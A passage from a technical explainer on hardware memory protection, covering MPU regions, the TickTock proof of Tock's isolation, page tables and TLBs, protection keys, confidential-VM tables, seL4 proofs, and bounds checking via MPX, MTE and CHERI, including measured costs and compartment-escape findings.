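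Size and alignment rules can force a region to be larger than the data. On Armv7-M, a region's size must be a power of two and its start must be a multiple of its size. A task that needs 36 KiB therefore gets a 64 KiB region. The kernel can disable any of the region's eight equal *subregions*, but each is 8 KiB, so the task still has access to at least 40 KiB. The task can read anything stored in the extra 4 KiB unless the kernel leaves that space empty.

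Armv8-M mostly solves this problem by letting regions start and end at multiples of 32 bytes. RISC-V can also describe an arbitrary range, but doing so often takes the address registers of two entries. Real chips may offer less than the specification allows. According to the OpenHW Foundation, its CVA6 processor has at most 16 entries and cannot protect a region smaller than eight bytes. RISC-V also lets chipmakers fix any PMP field at zero, and the processor then ignores writes to that field. Careful firmware therefore reads each rule back after writing it.

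An MPU holds the rules for only one task at a time, so the kernel must replace them whenever it switches tasks. On Arm's chips, it must then execute two synchronising instructions. If the kernel gets any of this wrong, the new task may run with the old task's permissions. On RISC-V, an operating system in supervisor mode cannot write to the PMP registers, so it must call machine-mode firmware to change them. RISC-V International's *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)*, now a ratified specification, gives supervisor mode its own region list.

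### What a proof found in Tock

If this setup code makes a region too large, the mistake is hard to notice because everything runs normally, even though a task can read memory that it shouldn't. A region that is too small is easier to notice because the program crashes.

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Tock, an operating system for microcontrollers. *Tock* (2026) reports that the system secures 10 million computers and that most embedded systems, unlike Tock, let every driver and application access all of memory. Google uses Tock in its security chip, and Microsoft in its Pluton 2 security processor. The kernel is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents many memory errors, but applications can be in any language, so Tock needs the MPU to contain them.

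In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that Tock's isolation works. They used Flux, which checks Rust code against written conditions before the code runs. One condition was that the memory an application can access ends before the kernel's memory begins. Flux could not prove this, and after many hours the researchers found that the condition was sometimes false.

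The cause was Armv7-M's subregions. Tock puts a block of kernel data, the *grant region*, directly above each application's memory. Suppose an application asks for 6,700 bytes and the kernel needs 1,492, or 8,192 in total. Tock covers this memory with two MPU regions of 4,096 bytes, each divided into 512-byte subregions. The application needs fourteen subregions, so Tock gives it access to 7,168 bytes. The kernel's data starts at byte 6,700, so the application can access the first 468 bytes of it. Tock's developers had written a check for such overlaps, but it was inadequate.

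Another bug was that the code for switching from the kernel to an application left out the step that takes the processor out of privileged mode, so an application could bypass the MPU even if every region was configured correctly. A third bug let an application request a memory size that made the kernel subtract one from zero. The result wrapped around to the largest possible number and crashed the kernel. This did not expose any data, though the researchers point out that a similar error easily could have.

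They found seven previously unknown bugs, five in the code that sets up the MPU and two in the code that handles interrupts. Six of the seven broke isolation. Tock's developers had already dealt with reports of similar problems in 2018, 2020 and 2022. This is a poor record for an open-source system focused on security, and less carefully examined systems seem unlikely to do better.

### What the researchers proved, and what it cost

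Rindisbacher and colleagues then built TickTock, a modified version of Tock. The original code calculated the application's memory and the hardware's regions together, discarded some of the results and recalculated them later, so the kernel's record could differ from what the MPU enforced. In TickTock, the kernel requests large enough regions from the hardware-specific code, then reads back the regions' actual end and puts its own data after that point.

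The TickTock proof shows that an application can access its own code, stack, data and heap (the memory it requests while running), and nothing else. It connects the rule for how memory should be laid out, the kernel's record of each application's layout, and the bits the kernel writes to the MPU. The proof covers all the Armv7-M chips that Tock supports and three 32-bit RISC-V platforms, but it covers the interrupt and switching code only on Armv7-M. It doesn't cover Armv8-M.

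The researchers measured the speed on an Arm chip, in processor cycles:

| Operation | Tock | TickTock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from an application to the kernel and back | 32,640 | 32,740 | +0.3% |
| Setting up the MPU | 91 | 98 | +8% |
| Changing the size of an application's memory | 1,079 | 845 | −22% |
| Allocating kernel memory for an application | 1,290 | 641 | −50% |

The slower MPU setup adds about seven cycles, which is negligible next to a full switch. TickTock also wasted slightly more memory in one test, with 5.6% unused against Tock's 3.1%. The proof needed about 3,600 lines of conditions for 22,000 lines of code. Rindisbacher and colleagues compare this with earlier verified operating systems, whose proofs were often 10 to 100 times the size of the kernel. However, many of those proofs showed that the whole kernel works correctly, not just that it isolates applications.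 Flux checks everything in about three minutes, so developers can repeat the proof whenever they change the code.

The result still depends on some unproved parts. Flux does not check 125 of the 2,581 functions, although the researchers proved the facts behind 14 of them with another tool. Flux and the Rust compiler could have bugs. The researchers based their description of the MPU on the Arm and RISC-V manuals, so the proof holds only on chips that follow those manuals. It would not hold on a core that ignored the priority between entries, like the one in the GitHub report.

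## Page tables and permissions on virtual memory

An MPU stores its rules in a few registers, so a kernel can run out of regions. Phones, laptops and servers mostly store their rules in page tables in main memory, with one entry for each 4,096-byte page.

### One address through three tables

RISC-V's *Supervisor-Level ISA, Version 1.13* defines several table formats for 64-bit processors. The smallest, Sv39, uses 39 bits of each address. A flat table would need 2²⁷ entries of eight bytes, or a gigabyte for every program, so Sv39 uses a three-level tree of tables. Each table has 512 entries and fills one page, and the kernel leaves out the tables for address ranges that the program doesn't use.

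Suppose a program reads virtual address 0x0000000040403008. The MMU splits it at the bit positions that the University of San Francisco's *sv39 paging* gives:

| Bits | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 63–39 | 0 | Must all equal bit 38, or the read faults |
| 38–30 | 1 | Entry number in the root table |
| 29–21 | 2 | Entry number in the second table |
| 20–12 | 3 | Entry number in the third table |
| 11–0 | 8 | Byte within the page |

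A register called `satp`, which applications cannot write, holds the physical page number of the root table. If that number is 0x80200, the table starts at 0x80200000, and entry 1 is eight bytes further on. The lowest ten bits of an entry hold flags, and the bits above them hold a page number. The MMU reads three entries:

| Entry | Physical address | Contents | Page number | Flags that are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
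| Root table, entry 1 | 0x80200008 | 0x20080401 | 0x80201 | V |
| Second table, entry 2 | 0x80201010 | 0x20080801 | 0x80202 | V |
| Third table, entry 3 | 0x80202018 | 0x20048C53 | 0x80123 | V, R, U, A |

V means the entry is valid. R, W and X permit reading, writing and executing, and a valid entry with all three off points to another table. U lets applications use the page, and A records that something has accessed it. The third entry permits the read, so the MMU adds the offset 8 to the start of page 0x80123 and sends out physical address 0x80123008.

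Other reads by the same program might go differently:

| Virtual address | Flags in the last entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0x40404008 | None | Page fault, because the entry is not valid |
| 0x40405008 | V, R, W, A | Page fault, because only the kernel may use the page |
| 0x40406008 | V, X, U, A | Page fault, although the program may run code from the page |

The kernel can also set permissions in a higher-level table, where one entry covers 2 megabytes or 1 gigabyte. This saves memory and time, but everything in that range then has the same permissions. Even with ordinary pages, the kernel cannot hide a 32-byte key from a program that is allowed to read the rest of the page.

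A page-table permission applies to one mapping of a physical page, whereas IBM's storage keys applied to the memory itself. Programs share memory by having the same physical page number, such as 0x80123, in their tables, and each table can set different flags for it. To find out who can read a page, an auditor therefore has to search every table on the machine for its number.

### Clearing old translations

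Three extra memory reads for every load would make programs very slow, so processors keep recent translations and their permissions in a cache called the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB). The TLB can still hold an old permission after the kernel has changed the page table entry.

For example, suppose the kernel takes physical page 0x80123 away from program A and gives it to program B, which stores a password there. Even after the kernel clears A's page table entry, a processor core that still has the old translation cached would let A read the password. RISC-V allows a processor to use any translation that has been valid at any time since the kernel last executed an SFENCE.VMA instruction for that address. The old translation may be cached even if A hasn't used the page lately, because the processor may walk the page tables ahead of time for any address and store the results.

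SFENCE.VMA affects only the hardware thread that executes it. The kernel must therefore interrupt the other threads, have each execute the instruction, and wait for their replies before it gives the page to B. This procedure, called a *TLB shootdown*, takes time, but a kernel that skips it to run faster has a security hole.

Granting a permission is less urgent, because a thread that uses an old entry for a page that has just become readable will at worst cause an unnecessary fault. The kernel can then clear the old entry and restart the load, so RISC-V lets it postpone the instruction in this case.

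Many processors also label each cached translation with a number that identifies the program's address space, so the kernel does not have to clear the cached translations at every switch between programs. The kernel must clear a number's old translations before reusing it. It must also avoid marking a private page as *global* (shared by every address space), because the processor could then apply one program's translation while another is running.

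### Read permission on x86, and execute-only memory

RISC-V page table entries have a read bit, but ordinary x86 entries do not. An x86 entry has bits that control whether a page is present, writable, accessible to applications and executable. An application can read any page that is present and accessible to applications. To block reads using only these bits, the kernel must mark the page as absent or kernel-only, which also prevents the application from executing code there.

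The page at 0x40406008 in the example is *execute-only*. Arm's 64-bit processors can also give applications such pages. Execute-only pages help defend against attacks built from fragments of a program's own code, because attackers must first find the fragments and can't use loads to search these pages.

Execute-only memory offers fairly narrow protection. On RISC-V, the kernel can set a status bit, MXR, that makes executable pages readable too. An attacker may also learn something about hidden code by running it and watching the results. Execute-only memory also cannot hide model weights from the program that computes with them, because the program must load them as data.

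### Keeping the kernel out of user pages

The U bit also restricts the kernel. By default, a RISC-V kernel faults if it reads or writes a page that applications can use. This protects against a common type of attack, in which an attacker fills a page with fake kernel data and then uses a bug to make the kernel follow a pointer to it.

The kernel sometimes needs an application's data, such as a file name. It then turns on a status bit called SUM, copies the data and turns the bit off again. Intel's version of this protection is called *supervisor mode access prevention*, and Arm's is called *privileged access never*. None of them stops a malicious kernel, which can turn the protection off.

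RISC-V has no such override for executing code, so the kernel can never run instructions through a page table entry with the U bit on. It can, however, map the same physical page through a second entry with U off.

### Protection keys

Changing the permissions on many pages is slow, because the kernel has to edit each entry and clear the old translations. *Protection keys* avoid this. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* describes the x86 version, in which four bits of each page-table entry hold a key number from 0 to 15. A 32-bit register called PKRU has two bits for each key, one that blocks all data access and one that blocks only writes. Each thread has its own PKRU value.

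For instance, a web server could keep its private encryption key in pages with protection key 5 and turn on bit 10 of PKRU, which blocks access to them. A load from those pages then faults, even though the page table permits it. When the server needs to sign something, it turns bit 10 off, reads the encryption key and turns the bit back on.

The server does this without calling the kernel, because applications can write to PKRU themselves. That makes protection keys fast but weak against hostile code. An attacker who tricks the server into reading past the end of a buffer gets a fault, but one who can run instructions inside the server can turn off bit 10 first. With IBM's storage keys, only privileged software could change the program's key. An x86 sandbox can try to compensate by searching untrusted code for instructions that write to PKRU and refusing to run code that contains them.

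Memory protection keys still apply when the kernel reads memory for a program in an ordinary system call. But some kernel threads, such as those that serve Linux's io_uring interface, use a default register value, so their accesses may not follow the program's settings.

Because PKRU does not affect instruction fetches, an x86 kernel can make code execute-only by giving its pages a key that blocks data access, although the program could undo this. The arm64 version has only eight keys, but its register has separate read, write and execute permissions for each key.

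### Second-stage tables

A guest operating system, which runs under a hypervisor, manages its own page tables. If the MMU used only those tables, the guest's kernel could write any physical page number into an entry and read another guest's memory. Processors therefore translate the resulting address again, using *second-stage tables* that the hypervisor controls. Intel calls these extended page tables, and AMD calls them nested page tables.

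Suppose the program in the example runs in a guest. The guest's tables still produce 0x80123008, but this is now a *guest physical address*. The hypervisor's table might map guest page 0x80123 to physical page 0x1A0456, which makes the real address 0x1A0456008. If the guest's kernel writes a different page number into its own table, the MMU looks up that number in the hypervisor's table too. If the hypervisor's table has no entry for it, the read faults and control passes to the hypervisor.

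Both stages of translation have to permit an access, so the hypervisor can make a page unreadable for the whole guest, including its kernel. Intel's second-stage entries have a separate read bit, which its ordinary page table entries lack. Windows uses second-stage tables to keep some memory from its own kernel, and *Download More RAM* bypassed this protection.

Two-stage translation is slow when the result isn't cached. With three levels in each stage, the MMU may need 15 table reads before it can fetch the data. Each of the three guest entries takes three second-stage reads to locate and one to read, and translating the final address takes another three. Guillotine's model cores have no second stage, so they avoid these extra reads.

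### Tables that restrict the hypervisor

A hypervisor that writes the second-stage tables can give itself access to any guest's pages. Trusted execution environments for virtual machines are meant to prevent this by adding a check that the hypervisor does not control.

AMD's SEV-SNP records each page's owner in a protected table called the *reverse map table*. The entry for page 0x1A0456 might assign it to virtual machine 7 as guest page 0x80123. If the hypervisor maps the page elsewhere in that machine's memory, the next access to it as private memory faults. The hypervisor can instruct the processor to reassign the page, but the page then loses its "validated" mark, and the virtual machine gets an exception if it tries to use the page. The table blocks the hypervisor's writes but not its reads, which return only encrypted data.

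Arm's CCA also blocks reads with a *granule protection table*, which assigns each physical page to one of four worlds: normal, secure, realm (for protected virtual machines) or root (for the most privileged firmware). A hypervisor in the normal world that reads a realm page gets a fault, even if its own page tables permit the read. All realms belong to the same world, so a small monitor, rather than this table, keeps them apart using second-stage tables.

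With each added table, someone else has to be trusted:

| Table | Who controls it | Whose reads it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Page table | The kernel | Applications |
| Second-stage table | The hypervisor | A guest's kernel and applications |
| Arm's granule protection table | Firmware in the root world | The hypervisor and everything it runs |

### Trusting whoever writes the tables

In the example, the page at 0x40405008 belongs to the kernel. Turning on the U bit in its page table entry would let the program read it. A kernel bug that lets a program change the single byte containing that bit could therefore expose the page. Attackers have also corrupted page tables through memory errors, and have used Meltdown to read kernel pages without changing the tables.

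Large kernels probably have many such bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies thousands of bugs. A *microkernel* runs as little code as possible in privileged mode and moves drivers and file systems into ordinary programs. seL4, which Heiser helped create, is a microkernel with about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, few enough for a mathematical proof.

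On seL4, a program needs a *capability* to use a page. A capability is a record in kernel memory that identifies an object and the rights to it. To map a page, a program asks the kernel to put the page's capability into a page-table object. At startup, the kernel gives the capabilities for all free memory to one initial program, which distributes them and so determines what memory other programs can read.

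The proof has several layers, which a computer has checked. The first shows that the C code does exactly what its specification describes, and it took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Another shows that the specification enforces confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn information it has no authority to read. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that a program is not allowed to read, the program must observe the same thing in both. This rules out both direct reads and leaks through the kernel's own variables.

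### What the seL4 proof leaves out

The confidentiality result holds only for certain builds of the kernel. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists it for one 32-bit Arm board and one 64-bit RISC-V board. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced that it had finished the same proof for 64-bit Arm. x86, which many servers use, has a proof that the code matches its specification but no proof of confidentiality. All the proofs assume a single core. The confidentiality guarantee applies only between groups of programs that seL4's domain scheduler separates, not between arbitrary pairs of threads.

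seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining gaps:

| Outside the proof | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hardware faults and tampering | Aliasing, as in BadRAM, could expose a page that the tables protect |
| TLB and cache handling | A program could keep reading a page that it has lost |
| About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm | The kernel could fail to clear a register when it switches programs |
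| About 1,200 lines of boot code | The kernel could start with the wrong permissions |
| Direct memory access | A device could read or overwrite protected memory |
| Timing | A program could infer a secret from how long operations take |

The seL4 proofs don't cover the TLB, which is a notable omission because failing to clear it can easily expose data. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes extending the proofs to the TLB as a "hitherto-unsolved problem". The group is also working on ways to prove that timing doesn't leak information.

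The seL4 project reports no defects in the proved properties of verified code since it completed the first proof in 2009, but it has found small defects in every class of unverified code. Version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) fixed a bug that could crash even verified 32-bit Arm configurations. The proof did not rule out this bug because it assumed that cache operations were correct. The release also fixed a bug in an unverified x86 configuration that let a guest and its monitoring program together run their own code in kernel mode, where they could have changed any page table. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of the unproved code, and the seL4 project credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues.

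The proof also does not cover whether the initial program gave out the right capabilities. For the 32-bit Arm board, seL4 has a verified program that sets up the system from a written list of every component's permissions. People can review this list before the system starts, and *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) uses a similar list to check teams of AI agents. But if the list gives an untrusted component access to the page that holds an encryption key, the kernel will map the page, and the component can read the key while the proof still holds.

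## Bounds checks attached to pointers

Page tables and region lists apply to a whole program, so the code in a web server that handles visitors' messages can usually read the server's encryption key too. Protection keys can restrict access to a few groups of pages, but separating every piece of data requires a check on each *pointer*, a stored address that the program uses to find data.

### Heartbleed

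The best-known failure of this type is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. OpenSSL is a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. Either end of a connection could send a short "heartbeat" message to check that the other was still there, and the receiver had to send the contents back. The message stated the length of its contents in a 16-bit number, and OpenSSL copied that many bytes into the reply without checking that the message was that long.

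An attacker could send a few bytes and state a length of 65,535. The server copied those bytes and whatever followed them in its memory, up to that length, and sent everything to the attacker. This is a *buffer over-read*. The extra bytes might include passwords or the server's private key, and the attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. The MMU did not raise a fault because the server was allowed to read the pages involved.

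The fix was a simple comparison of the two lengths. Most system software is written in C and C++, which leave such comparisons to the programmer, and programmers forget them. Microsoft and Google attribute about 70% of their reliability and security issues to memory mistakes, according to Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* Rewriting the code in Rust would prevent most of these mistakes but is often too expensive for programs with millions of lines.

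Hardware could do the comparison instead, but an ordinary C pointer holds only an address, not the size of the buffer. Designers have tried storing the size in several places where the hardware can read it.

### Intel MPX

Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), which reached the market in 2015, left pointers unchanged and stored their bounds in separate tables. The compiler added instructions that compared an address with the lower and upper bounds before the program used it. The processor had only four bounds registers, so a program with more than four pointers had to keep fetching bounds from the tables.

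On a 64-bit machine, each eight-byte pointer in memory needed a 32-byte table entry, which held the two bounds, a copy of the pointer and some reserved space. The copy let code compiled with MPX run alongside older code. If a library compiled without MPX changed a pointer, the copy no longer matched and the processor treated the pointer as having no bounds, so the program lost some of its protection without warning.

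*Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2018) found that MPX made programs about 50% slower on average, even with the better of two compilers, and up to four times slower in the worst case. Software-only checks could achieve similar speeds, so there was little reason to use special hardware. MPX could also raise false alarms or miss errors in programs with several threads, because it stored a pointer and its bounds in separate steps and another thread could change one of them in between.

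The GCC compiler dropped MPX in 2019, Linux did the same in 2020, and Intel left it out of later processors. The bounds tables seem to have been the main mistake, because they added memory accesses to the program and the bounds in them could stop matching the pointers.

### Memory tagging

Arm's *Memory Tagging Extension* (MTE) uses tags instead of stored bounds. It gives each 16-byte block of memory, called a *granule*, a four-bit tag, and puts a matching tag in otherwise unused bits of the pointer. The hardware compares the two tags each time the program uses the pointer.

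Suppose a 64-byte buffer starts at 0x5000 and its four granules have tag 3. The next object, which contains a key, has tag 10. A pointer to the buffer also has tag 3, so the program can use it to read 0x5000 to 0x503F. If the program uses it to read 0x5040, the tags differ and the hardware reports a fault.

If the four-bit tags are random, a pointer that strays into an unrelated object has a 1 in 16 chance of matching its tag. An attacker who can keep trying, perhaps because the server restarts after each crash, has about a 51% chance of at least one match in 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)¹¹). A long over-read like Heartbleed's is much easier to catch because it has to match the tag of every object it crosses, and the chance of matching three random tags in a row is 1 in 4,096. Many memory allocators (the code that hands out memory to the rest of the program) also give neighbouring objects different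 tags, so the read fails as soon as it reaches the next object.

Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran each of their test bugs 200 times on a commercial Arm server, and MTE caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses. They attribute the misses to tags that happened to match, but random four-bit tags should catch about 94%, so something else may have contributed.

MTE misses some over-reads whatever tags are assigned. A 20-byte object occupies two granules, so a program can read 12 bytes past its end without being detected. MTE also does not detect reads that run from one field of an object into another. In these tests it did not protect global variables or the stack (the memory that functions use for their local variables), because only Android's software tools fully support protecting them. Linux cannot tag files that a program maps directly into memory, and some programs load model weights this way.

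MTE can check tags synchronously, which stops the program at the faulty instruction, or asynchronously, which reports the error when the program next enters the kernel. In asynchronous mode, the program may already have used the data by then.

Apple introduced its own version, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It kept the four-bit tags but always checks them synchronously, in the kernel and more than 70 system processes. The original MTE did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an attacker could reach that memory with a bad pointer. Apple's version checks these accesses when they come from tagged memory. Its allocators also keep different types of data on different pages, and its processors have extra protection against attacks that discover tags by measuring how the processor behaves. These changes make the tags harder to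 avoid or learn, but a random guess still succeeds 1 time in 16.

### What a CHERI pointer contains

*CHERI* (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which researchers at Cambridge have worked on for more than 15 years, puts the bounds in the pointers themselves, which are called *capabilities*. Unlike seL4's capabilities, they sit in the program's own registers and memory, and the program uses one whenever it loads or stores data.

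The draft specification for RISC-V processors, by RISC-V International (2024), makes each capability twice as wide as an ordinary address. On a 64-bit processor, it has 128 bits plus one hidden bit:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Address (64 bits) | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | The lowest address it may use (base) and the first address past the end (top) |
| Permissions | Reading, writing, executing and some special rights |
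| Type | Whether the capability is *sealed*, meaning nobody can use or change it until code with the right authority unseals it |
| Validity tag (1 hidden bit) | Whether the capability is genuine |

A program may access address A only if base ≤ A < top. Every byte of a read must pass this check, as with base and bound registers. The capability must also have a valid tag, be unsealed and permit that type of access. The page table and any region rules still apply, so a capability cannot give access to a page the kernel has withheld.

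The validity tag prevents forgery. The hardware keeps one tag for each aligned 16 bytes of memory, outside the addresses that software can use. If an ordinary instruction writes even one byte of a stored capability, the hardware clears the tag. An attacker who overwrites a pointer with a chosen address gets 128 bits of data that no instruction will accept as a pointer. CHERI's validity tag records only whether a capability is genuine, so the attacker cannot guess it as they might guess an MTE tag.

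New capabilities must be derived from existing ones, and no instruction can widen a valid capability's bounds or add a permission to it. When the processor starts, it provides one or more *root capabilities*, which typically cover all of memory with every permission. The firmware and kernel derive narrower ones for programs, whose allocators derive still narrower ones for individual objects.

### A read-only pointer to a 64-byte buffer

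Suppose a server's allocator has a capability for 64 KiB of memory starting at 0x40000000. A visitor's message occupies 64 bytes at 0x40001000, and an encryption key comes directly after it, at 0x40001040. The server wants to give another function a pointer that can read only the message. It takes three instructions:

| Step | Address | Base | Top | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original capability | 0x40000000 | 0x40000000 | 0x40010000 | Read, write, load and store capabilities |
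| YADDRW changes the address | 0x40001000 | 0x40000000 | 0x40010000 | The same |
| YBNDSWI sets the length to 64 | 0x40001000 | 0x40001000 | 0x40001040 | The same |
| YPERMC removes permissions | 0x40001000 | 0x40001000 | 0x40001040 | Read |

The validity tag stays on throughout, because each step keeps the same rights or reduces them. The function then tries some four-byte reads:

| Offset | Bytes requested | Result |
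|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x40001000–0x40001003 | Allowed |
| 60 | 0x4000103C–0x4000103F | Allowed, because the last byte is below the top |
| 62 | 0x4000103E–0x40001041 | Exception, because two bytes are outside |
| 64 | 0x40001040–0x40001043 | Exception, because the read starts at the top |

If the function has Heartbleed's bug and tries to copy 65,535 bytes, it gets an exception before it can read the first byte of the key.

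The function cannot extend the pointer's bounds either. If it tries to set the length to 128, the hardware clears the new capability's tag, and any attempt to use that capability causes an exception. The hardware does let the function move the address to 0x40001040, because C programs often keep a pointer just past the end of a buffer, but the function cannot read there.

The last step also removed the permission to load capabilities. If the message contained a valid capability for some other memory, the function could read its bytes but would get a copy with the tag off. To share a whole linked structure, such as a tree, a program can instead pass a pointer without the *load-mutable* permission. Every capability the receiver loads through that pointer loses its write permission. The receiver can then follow all the links in the tree but cannot change anything, and the sender does not have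 to make a copy.

These protections depend on narrow bounds being set. Suppose the server had kept the message in a 16-kilobyte buffer that it reuses for every visitor, with a pointer whose bounds covered the whole buffer. A request for 10,000 bytes would then be within bounds, and the reply would contain whatever earlier visitors had left there. CHERI compilers also do not normally set separate bounds for each field of an object, because doing so would break some existing programs. Meignan--Masson and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in small tests with per-field bounds turned on.

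### Compressed bounds

Two full 64-bit bounds and a 64-bit address would take 192 bits before any permissions. An early version of CHERI stored them in full, and its capabilities were 256 bits wide. Newer versions compress the bounds so that the whole capability fits in 128 bits.

As in scientific notation, a capability stores a few significant digits of each bound, called the *mantissa*, and an exponent that sets the size of the units. The higher bits of the bounds come from the address. Small objects can have bounds that are exact to the byte, but large ones have to start and end on multiples of a larger unit. The standard 64-bit format has a 14-bit mantissa, which can distinguish at most 16,384 positions, so the unit for a region of one mebibyte (2²⁰ bytes) must be at least 2²⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 64 bytes. The actual unit is somewhat larger because the format uses some of these bits for other purposes.

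If a program requests bounds that cannot be encoded exactly, YBNDSW returns a capability with its tag cleared. YBNDSRW instead rounds the bounds outward, but never beyond those of the original capability. Rounding can make part of the next object accessible, so an allocator has to leave empty space around large objects.

Because the bounds share bits with the address, moving the address too far from the buffer would change what the stored bits mean, so the hardware clears the tag. If a program moves a pointer far outside its array and then back again, the pointer may no longer work, although it would on an ordinary processor.

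### What CHERI and MTE cost in six databases

Meignan--Masson and colleagues were the first to compare MTE and CHERI side by side on a range of database programs. They ran MTE on a 192-core commercial server and CHERI on Morello, Arm's four-core prototype. They compared each with unprotected code on the same machine, so the percentages measure the overhead of the protection rather than the difference in speed between the machines.

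| Database | Slowdown with MTE | Slowdown with CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 1% | 5% |
| LevelDB, data in memory | 7% | 53% |
| LevelDB, data on disk | 1% | 48% |
| SQLite | None measurable | None measurable |
| LadyBugDB | 9–14% | Negligible |
| MySQL | Up to 6% | Not ported |
| DuckDB | Up to 5% on average | Ported only for simple queries |

According to the study's summary, CHERI's overhead is 20–60%, but of the four complete databases tested, only LevelDB was in that range. The summary fits the tests of individual data structures better. Inserting an item into one type of search tree took three times as long with CHERI, and a queue shared by two threads was more than nine times slower in the worst case. A complete database also spends time on other work, such as interpreting queries, which masks much of this slowdown.

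CHERI is slow in these cases mainly because its pointers are twice as large. The processor's caches hold half as many of them, and programs that constantly follow or update pointers slow down most. Memory use rose by up to 66% in Redis and LevelDB, but hardly at all in SQLite and LadyBugDB, which mostly find their data using integers. With MTE, reads on the server in this study fetched the tag together with the data with no added overhead, but the processor had to load the old tag before each write. In one test this raised cache misses from 179 million to 468 million. Allocating large blocks also became slower, because the allocator has to tag every granule.

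Adapting the software took more work for CHERI than for MTE. Redis needed about 140 new lines among 281,000, much of this for code that stored pointers in ordinary integers, which have no room for bounds. Redis also wrote across several neighbouring strings through a pointer to the first one, which CHERI forbids because each string has its own bounds. The researchers could not port MySQL because it needs OpenSSL, and they knew of no version of OpenSSL in which every pointer was a capability.

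CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access in the tests, including those on the stack and in global variables. That protection seems to justify a slowdown of a few percent for a program that holds valuable secrets and spends little time following pointers. MTE is a more realistic choice for a large existing program whose owners cannot change much of the code.

### Stale pointers

Bounds don't show whether a pointer is out of date. Suppose a program frees the 64-byte message buffer, and the allocator reuses the space for a password. An old capability for the message still has a valid tag and correct bounds, so a function that kept a copy can read the password. Programmers call this mistake *use after free*.

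MTE handles the use of freed memory by changing the memory's tag when the program frees it. Access through the old pointer then fails until the allocator reuses the memory, after which the pointer's tag may match the new one by chance. In the database study's tests, MTE caught 88% of these errors.

CHERI relies on software to stop old pointers from reaching reused memory. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, uses a method called *Cornucopia Reloaded*. The allocator quarantines freed memory instead of reusing it immediately. The system periodically searches all of the program's memory for capabilities that point into the quarantined areas and clears their tags before releasing the memory for reuse. An old pointer therefore cannot reach the password, but the program can still read the freed message until the search is finished, and the quarantine takes up memory. Morello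 Linux, another operating system for the prototype, does not have this protection.

Searching is slow because a program may have copied a capability to any number of places. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to disable all the copies at once. Each allocation gets a 21-bit number, or *colour*, and every capability for that allocation carries it. A table holds one bit for each of the 2²¹ colours, so it needs only 256 KiB. When the program frees the message, the system changes the bit for its colour, and the hardware refuses every capability with that colour.

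The allocator can reuse the memory immediately, and the system has to search for old capabilities only when it runs out of colours. PICASSO slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by about 5%, and real programs such as SQLite and PostgreSQL by 3–8% on average. It caught the errors in more than 2,800 test cases without a false alarm. Programs that allocate memory very rapidly can still use up two million colours, and one benchmark took 38% longer and needed about 80% more memory.

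PICASSO does not cover the stack. When a function returns, the program reuses the memory that held its local variables, but another part of the program may still have a pointer to them. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends the colours to the stack. A function gets a colour when it starts and loses it when it returns, so any pointer to its variables stops working. Programs call functions far more often than they allocate objects, so they would soon use up two million colours. FRESCO's compiler therefore assigns no colour to a function if pointers to its variables cannot outlive it. The hardware also divides memory into segments, each with its own two million colours.

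FRESCO protects both the stack and allocated memory, with an overhead of about 4% on the processor benchmarks and 10–14% on SQLite and PostgreSQL. Gülmez and colleagues argue that stack errors have become more urgent because AI agents are getting better at writing attacks. Both systems run on emulators and reprogrammable chips, and nobody sells a processor with either design.

None of these methods stops a program from reading a new buffer before it has written anything there. The pointer is valid and current, but the buffer may still contain data from its previous use. Neither MTE nor CHERI detected this error in the database study's tests. An allocator can prevent the old data from being read by filling memory with zeros before handing it out.

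### Capabilities that leak between compartments

CHERI can also divide one program into *compartments*. A server might give an image library from an outside supplier capabilities only for the library's own code and data and the image it has to process. If the supplier is malicious, the library should not be able to read the server's private key, even though the key is in the same process and mapped by the same page table.

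In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Morello. They assumed that an attacker controls the code of one library and that the hardware works correctly, which excludes attacks that cause errors by disturbing the chip. They found four ways out of a compartment. In their final demonstration, a malicious library obtained a private key from the main program.

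The library found real capabilities that other software had left within its reach, rather than forging any. One source was the *dynamic linker*, the code that loads libraries and connects them to the program. The linker has capabilities for everything it has loaded. On both operating systems, a library could call ordinary linker functions to obtain capabilities for all the other libraries and the main program.

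Leftover memory was another source of capabilities. Functions often return without clearing the stack, and allocators often free memory without erasing it, so old capabilities stay there with their tags set. The researchers wrote a program that starts with one capability, scans all the memory that capability covers, and repeats the scan for each valid capability it finds until there are no new ones. A single leftover pointer can expose much of a program's memory if the memory it leads to contains more pointers.

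This weakness comes from keeping permissions in the same memory as ordinary data. With page tables, a program that finds an old address in memory gains no new rights, but a CHERI pointer is itself a permission, so failing to clear old pointers can create a security hole. Software can reduce the risk by clearing memory and by sharing buffers through capabilities that cannot load other capabilities, like the one in the 64-byte example. However, operating systems and libraries contain decades of code written without this risk in mind. CHERI's hardware reliably stops a buggy function from reading past its buffer, but the evidence that it can contain deliberately malicious code on these two systems is much weaker.

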